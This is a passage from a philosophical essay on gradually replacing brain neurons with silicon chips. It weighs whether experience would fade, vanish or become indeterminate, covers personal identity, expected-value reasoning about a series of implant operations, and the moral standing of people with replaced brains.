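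Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues by elimination for the opposite conclusion, that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious things, or there are borderline cases. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive and argues that even their supporters would probably have to choose between the other two.

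He argues against a sharp line by pointing out that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through the brain. If consciousness began abruptly, like water freezing, we should expect many other properties to change at the same moment. But the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and animal species does not show that this always happens. If little else needs to change when consciousness begins, it is hard to see why consciousness matters to what we do.

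A defender of the sharp line could say that consciousness starts with a tiny amount, just as having a penny is only slightly different from having no money. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to identify an animal with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a small grey dot.

He also offers an explanation of why borderline consciousness seems inconceivable. We try to imagine what it would be like, but if it were definitely like something, it would not be a borderline case. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would see no borderline cases of baldness, even if the crowd contained many. He replies to Antony and Simon that their arguments show at most that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people might have thought that being alive had a sharp boundary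 and that there was a gradual range of metals between lead and gold. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse. Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023) criticizes Antony and Simon on grounds concerning the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge.

Michael Tye finds both positions compelling. As a reviewer of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) observes, faint experience is still definitely experience, just as a dim light is still definitely a light, yet physicalism seems to imply that consciousness can be indeterminate. Tye proposes that all matter has a sharp, basic property, which he calls consciousness*, and that a creature is conscious when such matter is arranged in the right way. It can be indeterminate whether a creature has the right arrangement, and so whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a fundamental property to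 nature to satisfy a demand about conceivability that we should reject.

Life-based theorists have their own reason to side with Schwitzgebel. If being conscious is a way of being alive, and life has borderline cases, consciousness should have them too. Mogensen argues that insisting on a sharp boundary when arguing against such a theorist comes close to begging the question. That is a fair reply to someone who relies only on the intuition that the boundary is sharp, but it is weaker against Simon, whose premises don't involve biology. To answer him, a life-based theorist also needs Schwitzgebel's point about incomplete concepts.

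Even if borderline consciousness exists, the middle of the replacement series would be an unusual example of it. Schwitzgebel's candidates include animals of intermediate sophistication, whose experience, if they have any, may be much simpler than ours. Mogensen's intermediate subject can do everything a human being can, yet he is on the borderline between having a vivid headache and having no experience at all. Schwitzgebel's comparison with vehicles makes this easier to accept. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally to be vehicles, but a motor home without its wheels is a borderline vehicle. A half-silicon brain might similarly be a borderline case without having a weak or simple kind of experience.

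David Papineau instead locates the indeterminacy in the word "conscious". In human beings, a certain neural property always occurs together with a certain functional property, and he thinks the word's meaning doesn't determine which of them it refers to. He compares this with an Inuit word for whale oil after traders had introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word applied to the new product if it referred to anything with that appearance and use, but not if it referred only to a substance from whales. On this view, Robot itself would be a borderline case because it has the functional property without the neural one, and Claim 1 would be neither true nor false of it. Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is indeterminate in this way because he thinks it refers to one obvious property that all our experiences share.

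### The same experience in smaller amounts

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) proposes that Joe could have less experience than the original person but the same kind of experience. He argues that two brains in exactly the same painful state have two experiences of pain, because otherwise it would not be wrong to create a second brain in agony when one already existed. The amount of pain can therefore increase without any change in how the pain feels.

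Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience need not be a whole number. For simplicity, he assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If each of its components had only a 99% chance of responding correctly, but all happened to do so on one occasion, the computer would go through the same states as a reliable one. The components could be made less and less reliable until each responded at random. Even if they then happened to produce the same sequence of states, the computer would no longer be running the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would stop at a precise level of reliability. It also could not disappear piece by piece, since every part of it depends on equally unreliable components. He suggests that the amount of experience falls instead, so that a computer might have 0.85 of an experience whose quality was unchanged.

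If the quantity of a pain falls from one unit to 0.3, the pain feels the same to the person who has it. There is less pain only in the sense in which there is less when one person suffers instead of two. Bostrom applies this to Joe, who would still see bright red and feel a throbbing headache, but the quantity of these experiences would be smaller. Joe would not be mistaken about his experience, because its quality would not have changed.

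This is different from saying it is less true that Joe is conscious. As Mogensen points out in his draft, "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. Bostrom considers describing his cases as indeterminate, but suggests we could then make our concept of a mind more precise by allowing fractions.

Mogensen objects that Bostrom does not say what happens in the rest of the series. If the quality of the experience stays the same however far the quantity falls, Mogensen thinks Robot must be conscious too. If the quality stays the same until the last replacement and then disappears, experience is lost suddenly, which Bostrom agrees is implausible.

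Bostrom may have an answer to this. Suppose the quantity of experience matches the proportion of living neurons. Just before the last replacement, the person still has a vivid headache, but only one 86-billionth of the original quantity, and afterwards he has none. The quality disappears at that step, but the quantity falls no more than at any earlier step. Chalmers objected to sudden loss partly because it would require a jump in some magnitude, and here there is none.

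The proposal could also help defenders of the milder cell version, who otherwise have to say that experience fades. Each living neuron would contribute to the quantity of a headache but not to how much it hurt, so Joe could describe his headache correctly until the end. But these defenders would need to explain why living tissue affects the quantity of experience. In Bostrom's example, the quantity falls because the components become less reliable, whereas the chips in the replacement series are as reliable as the neurons they replace.

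## What gradual merger with machines would put at risk

Some people hope to go through something like the replacement series themselves. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks humans and machines could become one. A person might merge gradually, getting a memory chip at 40, a new visual cortex at 55, and further replacements over the following decades. The risk to that person depends on which answer to the replacement argument is right.

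| What happens to experience | What the person loses | When | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | No experience | Never | Nobody could confirm it by asking |
| It fades | Some vividness or detail with each chip, and eventually everything | From the first chips onwards | Nobody |
| It vanishes suddenly | Everything | At a single step, which nobody can identify | Nobody |
| It becomes indeterminate | First the definite fact of having experiences, then experience itself | Around the middle of the series | Nobody |
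| Function changes too | Abilities as well as experience | As small differences between chips and neurons add up | The person, relatives or doctors, if the changes are large enough |

Only the last possibility would produce any warning signs, and people could still miss them. If each of 100 operations slowed someone's recall by 5 milliseconds, nobody would notice a difference from one operation to the next, but by the end recall would take half a second longer. To detect the slowdown, doctors would have to compare the patient's recall with records from before the first operation.

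### Moravec's transfer

In *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) describes the transfer as an operation on an awake patient. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The surgeon then adjusts the program until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly. The patient can press a button, as often as they like, to let the program briefly take over from the tissue. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the program wakes up in a new one.

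Moravec writes that the patient should experience no difference when pressing the button. But the patient would report no difference even if some experience had gone, for the same reason that Schneider's chip test fails. Pressing the button shows only whether the program sends the right signals.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec gives another version, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons and sometimes merges several simulations into one "equivalent but more efficient program". Even someone who accepts Chalmers's argument should be wary of this merging. Moravec's example of such a shortcut is the young Gauss, who added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. He got the same answer, 5,050, as he would have by adding them one by one, but through different steps. A merged program could likewise give the right outputs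 without keeping the brain's functional organization, and organizational invariance would then not guarantee that the patient still had the same experiences, or any.

### Chalmers's defence and Schneider's caution

Chalmers defended gradual uploading in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the source of his *Mind Uploading*. He considers gradual uploading the safest way to move from a brain to a computer, and would happily do it if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body. He admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could produce consciousness, but says the same is true of neurons. He knows of no principled difference between the two, so he thinks we should assume by default that both can produce it.

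He also predicts that partial uploading will convince most people. Once their friends and relatives have silicon in their heads and behave normally, few will seriously think these people feel nothing. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if their friends' experience had faded, so their conviction would not be evidence that it hadn't.

Susan Schneider urges more caution in *Artificial You* (2019). In an excerpt in Nautilus, she warns that if AI cannot be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end their life as a conscious being. In another excerpt, she imagines a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements, including "Human Calculator", which gives customers extraordinary mathematical ability, and "Hive Mind", which lets them experience the innermost thoughts of people they love. A customer could buy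 a dangerous number of chips there without any one purchase seeming important.

In UConn Today's *Q&A* (2020), she strongly supports using brain chips to treat severe memory problems, but wants people to understand the philosophical questions before replacing parts of their brains. She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she suspects we can eventually learn whether microchips can support consciousness.

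Chalmers can accept Schneider's warning, because it only concerns what follows if chips cannot support experience. They differ over how to act while that question is unresolved. Chalmers's default may be reasonable for someone who is only forming an opinion about silicon. But a patient deciding on surgery already has a brain that supports experience, and has only a philosophical argument that the chips would too. Schneider's caution therefore seems wiser when the chips offer little benefit.

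### Surviving as the same person

Even if experience continues, the person who had the surgery may not survive. If surgeons destroyed someone's brain while an exact duplicate woke up next door, there would be as much experience as before, but it might belong to somebody else. John Danaher makes a similar point in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. People who hope to upload themselves want to preserve their own stream of experience, and they would take little comfort in the computer being conscious if the consciousness was not theirs.

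If a person consists of memories, character and plans, the person might survive in a silicon brain that feels nothing. Chalmers says this would be a "zombified existence", with far less meaning and value.

Chalmers argues that a person would survive gradual uploading. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. After one month, he is presumably still Dave. If he remains the same person from each month to the next, he is still Dave after 100 months. Anyone who denies this seems committed to saying that in some month, replacing 1% of his brain killed him. One could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and asks whether the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be gradually killing us too.

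He also argues that replacing a few neurons wouldn't interrupt Dave's stream of consciousness, so a single stream would run through the whole process, which he thinks is an extremely strong reason to say that the original person survives. But the argument assumes that silicon preserves experience. A life-based theorist could accept that Dave's survival depends on his stream of consciousness, and conclude that Dave ends when the stream does.

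Moravec's simpler account of survival rejects "body identity", on which a person is a particular body, in favour of "pattern identity", on which a person is the pattern and process in the head and body. A faithful copy would then be exactly as good as the original. In the Nautilus excerpt, Schneider objects that there could be two copies. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has his brain scanned to continue as an android, but after the scan he is still in his dying body and the android is someone else.

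Moravec thinks two copies would at first be the same person, as a sentence printed in many books is still one message, but would become different people as their experiences diverged. But if each copy is the person from before the copying, it is hard to see how they could be different people. Chalmers, following Derek Parfit, suggests that someone might survive as both copies without being identical to either.

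Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which she says would rule out surviving any kind of uploading. This requirement is a weaker objection to chips that replace neurons inside the skull, since the brain stays where it is and changes a little at a time. But she worries that if people are essentially their brains and bodies, changing the material could end the person even if experience continued. Too many enhancements might also end the person if survival depends on keeping the same overall psychology.

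Philosophers disagree about which theory of personal identity is right. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological theory, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact. Because of this disagreement, even someone certain that silicon preserves experience would have a reason to hesitate before merging with machines.

### A hundred small decisions

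Suppose that someone is considering 100 operations, each of which replaces 1% of the brain. They give 80% credence to the view that experience stays the same, and 20% to a theory on which it falls in proportion to living tissue. If that theory is true, each operation removes 1% of full experience, so the expected cost of each is 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%. After *n* operations, the expected percentage of experience left is:

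*E = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (100 − n) = 100 − 0.2n*

The 100 operations together therefore carry an expected loss of 20%. Someone who counted only noticeable losses would count none for any operation, and would accept each one for any gain, such as a slightly better memory for names. They would complete all 100 and face a one-in-five chance of having no experience left. Breaking the decision into small steps makes this mistake easier to make but doesn't create it, because the person already left out an expected loss at the first operation and would have done so even if there had been only one.

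Repeated success should not reassure them either. As with the chip test, both theories predict that nothing will seem different, so after 50 operations they should still have a 20% credence in fading.

Gains worth more than 0.2% can make some operations worthwhile, but not necessarily all of them. A better memory does little for someone who no longer feels anything, so the value of the gains also depends on how much experience remains. Suppose that a year of the person's life is worth 100 points at the start, that each chip would add 0.25 points with full experience, and that the total value falls in proportion to experience. The expected value of a year after *n* operations is then:

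*V = (100 + 0.25n) × (1 − 0.002n)*

| Operations | Value with full experience | Expected share of experience | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 50 | 112.5 | 90% | 101.25 |
| 100 | 125 | 80% | 100 |

On these numbers, the person should stop after 50 operations. Each later operation puts at risk the gains from earlier ones as well as the original experience, and someone who has all 100 operations is, on average, no better off than at the start. If each gain were worth 0.2 points or less, they should refuse the first operation. They should have all 100 only if each gain were worth at least a third of a point. Expected values also don't show how bad the worst case is. The 100 points in the last row are the average of an 80% chance of 125 and a 20% chance of nothing, and many people would refuse to risk all their future experience on those odds.

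The person could gain much more than a better memory. Suppose they have two operations a year for 50 years. If experience falls in proportion to living tissue, they lose half of it on average over that period, or 25 years' worth. With a 20% credence that experience does fall this way, the expected loss is 5 years. If the silicon brain then runs for another 100 years, the expected gain is 80 years of full experience. This could be a good bet for someone with no other way to live longer.

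Waiting until brain tissue is failing would be less risky. Replacing healthy tissue at 40 puts decades of ordinary experience at risk, whereas tissue failing at 85 would soon be lost anyway. Moravec describes a version of this, in which a computer learns to work with the two halves of the brain and takes over as the brain dies of natural causes. When a chip replaces a dead neuron, even a life-based theorist should blame any loss of experience on the disease that killed the neuron. But the chips would hide the loss. If experience fades with living tissue, a parent might seem as alert as ever to their family while having hardly any experience left.

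### Stopping early, going back and keeping a living core

The best precaution depends on how experience is related to living tissue. If experience declines in proportion to living tissue, no stopping point is special, and someone who keeps a living core of 20% keeps only a fifth of their experience. If experience needs a third of the brain to be alive, the first 66 operations leave it intact and the 67th ends it. A large enough living core would then be very valuable. Under the limits used earlier to illustrate indeterminacy, the first 40 operations are safe and the next 20 produce borderline cases.

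If every neuron that produces an experience must be alive, surgeons could safely replace only tissue that doesn't contribute to experience. But if experience requires a living organism, the person might safely replace the whole brain, as long as they kept a living body. Moravec's patient discards the body, the worst possible choice on this view. Someone who takes several of these theories seriously has reason to keep both the body and a large part of the brain alive. If chips preserve experience, these precautions are unnecessary, but the person loses only the benefits of the chips they refused.

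Reversible operations are useful only if people can later learn more about whether replacement reduces experience. Restoring the living tissue would not itself reveal this, because the patient would remember the years with silicon as vivid either way. But scientists might learn from ordinary living brains that experience depends on metabolism. Suppose someone with 40 years left has replaced half their brain, and their experience has fallen by half. If the change is permanent, they lose 20 years' worth of experience. If scientists discover the problem after ten years and surgeons restore the living tissue, they lose only five. At a 20% credence that replacement has this effect, the expected loss falls from four years to one.

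This assumes that experience returns as the tissue is restored. In Sebastián and Martínez's tipping-point model, undoing the last operation would not be enough, and surgeons might have to restore another quarter of the brain. The discovery might also come too late to help, because brain replacement could spread before anyone understands its effects. Schwitzgebel expects a similar delay with AI, with people making thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

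### What present implants do

The implants that surgeons used in 2025 and 2026 add electrodes to the brain. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman describes how Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads that record the activity of neurons, which software interprets so that people with paralysis can control digital devices. The device is still experimental. More than 30 people had received it by November 2026, when Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study of whether a device is safe and effective. The trial is open to people with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement.

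Other implants restore speech or stimulate the brain. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a patient used a speech implant independently every day for two years and could work full time. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a stroke patient whose implant, from the company Cortec, stimulates his brain to support motor recovery and lets him control a computer by thought.

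None of these devices takes over the work of neurons in the way the replacement series requires. The speech implant reads signals from living neurons and turns them into words. Stimulation changes how living neurons behave but leaves them in place. In the decision example, these patients have not taken even the first of the 100 steps, and a life-based theory gives them no reason to fear that their experience has faded. The Library of Congress (2025) reports that artificial hippocampi are in development. These would come closer to replacement because they would take over some of the brain's work in forming memories.

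### Loss across a whole society

If replacement became common, an entire population could lose conscious experience without anyone noticing. Suppose each generation replaces ten percentage points more of the brain with chips than its parents did, and experience falls in proportion to living tissue. After ten generations, adults would feel nothing. They would still write love poems, complain about their backs and say that life is as vivid as it was for their grandparents. Historians who compared their diaries with ours would find no sign of the change, because replacing neurons with chips would not alter what people say or write.

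In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an advanced society, full of intricate, intelligent structures, in which no one is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". A society might reach that condition through gradual replacement, but not by replacing only adults' brains. As long as babies started life with living brains, the society would still contain conscious children, who would lose their experience as they grew up. To become completely unconscious, it would have to replace brains at or before birth, or create new members without living brains.

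Scientists in such a society would know that their brains were made of silicon, but they could not settle whether consciousness depends on life by examining their own experience. If replacement strengthens people's belief that experience depends on organization, as Chalmers expects it would in his own case, almost everyone might come to believe this, whether or not it was true. Evidence about whether life matters would have to come from comparisons among living brains, and would be easier to collect while many remained.

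A society can also hedge in a way that a single person cannot. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that complete replacement ends experience. If everyone undergoes it, there is a 20% chance that nobody feels anything. If only half the population does, the other half stays conscious whichever theory is true, so experience cannot disappear altogether. The expected share of people with experience also rises from 80% to 90%. People who want to keep their living brains would need a real opportunity to do so, including ways to earn a living alongside people whose chips make them more productive.

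### Denying standing to people who still feel

On the same credences, there is an 80% chance that people with silicon brains are as conscious as anyone else. A hospital that refused them anaesthetics because it believed silicon feels no pain would probably be causing its patients extreme pain. A court might rule such people dead and let their relatives inherit over their objections, or allow a company to switch them off when they could no longer pay for repairs. They could describe their pain as clearly as anyone, but officials who accepted a life-based theory would dismiss the descriptions as the output of a machine.

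Chalmers thinks that once we live with partly uploaded people, calling them zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity or gender zombies. A life-based theorist can reply that those groups all have living brains, whereas silicon is not alive, which is the difference that matters on their theory. This answers the charge that the theory is mere prejudice, but acting on it could still do terrible harm if it is false, even if there are respectable scientific reasons to believe it.

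*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an emulation of a whole human brain, and accepts that science may never conclusively rule out the view that consciousness requires biology. It argues that even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma had morally significant interests, anyone who treated her in ways that would seriously wrong a human being would need to justify taking that risk. At a chance of 80%, the case for protecting people with replaced brains is far stronger.

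Attributing consciousness too readily is also risky. Schwitzgebel warns that if AI systems only seem conscious, people might sacrifice real human interests for systems with no interests worth the sacrifice. The same could happen with people whose brains have been replaced. If a rescue team can reach only one of two people, and the one with a silicon brain feels nothing, saving that person leaves the only conscious one to die.

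A team that relied on expected experience would count the person with a silicon brain as 0.8 of a person and always save the other. That might be defensible in a single emergency, but as a general policy it would put a whole group last, even though its members are probably conscious. It seems better to give people with replaced brains full protection from pain, killing and theft, which usually takes little from anyone else. The chance that they feel nothing is a reason not to press others into the surgery, and a society can discourage it while protecting everyone who has already had it.

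Experience may not be the only thing that gives someone moral standing. Shepherd (2024) notes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* that only a few philosophers think a being can matter morally without being conscious. If they are right, it could be wrong to switch off a person with plans and relationships even if that person felt nothing. It would still be terrible for a whole society to lose experience, but its members would not simply be property.

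### Valuing lives on the borderline

If Mogensen is right, there would be no fact of the matter about whether some people with partly replaced brains have experiences, so more research would not settle how to treat them. Jonathan Birch (2022) considers the same problem for animals in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. He starts from the principle that interests a being consciously feels deserve higher priority than those of a similar being that feels nothing. He then examines four rules for cases where it is indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, and finds each one troubling.

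One rule lets people treat borderline beings either as conscious or as not conscious, provided that they are consistent. Applied to replaced brains, it would let a hospital arbitrarily decide that half-silicon patients are not conscious and then withhold painkillers from them permanently. Birch imagines intelligent birds who develop their own concept of consciousness and decide, as the rule equally permits, that mammals don't count as conscious. A society of silicon people could decide the same about people with living brains.

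Another rule requires us to treat borderline beings as fully conscious whenever they might suffer. This protects the half-silicon patient, but under it, an indefinite obligation counts as much as a definite one. If we could save only one of two people from torture, the rule would give us no reason to choose the one who definitely feels pain over one who is borderline.

Birch's other two rules also protect borderline beings from suffering, but favour those who are definitely conscious. One gives definitely conscious beings absolute priority, which, taken literally, would mean preventing one living person's headache before saving a million half-silicon people from torture. The other gives the interests of definitely conscious beings greater weight. With a weight of two, one living patient would count as much as two half-silicon patients with the same injury. This is less extreme, but nobody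 can say why the weight should be two and not three. Birch also worries that both rules favour beings merely because their brains resemble ours.

Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, is less troubled by borderline cases. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity but have no duty to give a million. If one more cent never makes the difference between a definite duty and none, then for some amounts it must be indeterminate whether you ought to give them. Dung adds that basing moral status on preferences or rationality wouldn't avoid the problem, since these have borderline cases too. He concludes that a limited number of such cases is no reason to deny that experience matters morally.

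Birch also thinks that ethics can cope with ordinary vagueness if there are few borderline cases. That may be true of animals, but people would choose how much of their brains to replace. If the best chips replaced half the brain and most people stopped there, nearly the whole population could be borderline cases. Birch's second rule seems the best of the four for such a society. Following it would seldom mean overlooking the interests of a definitely conscious person, because there would be few such people, whereas the first rule could leave millions of people without protection from pain.
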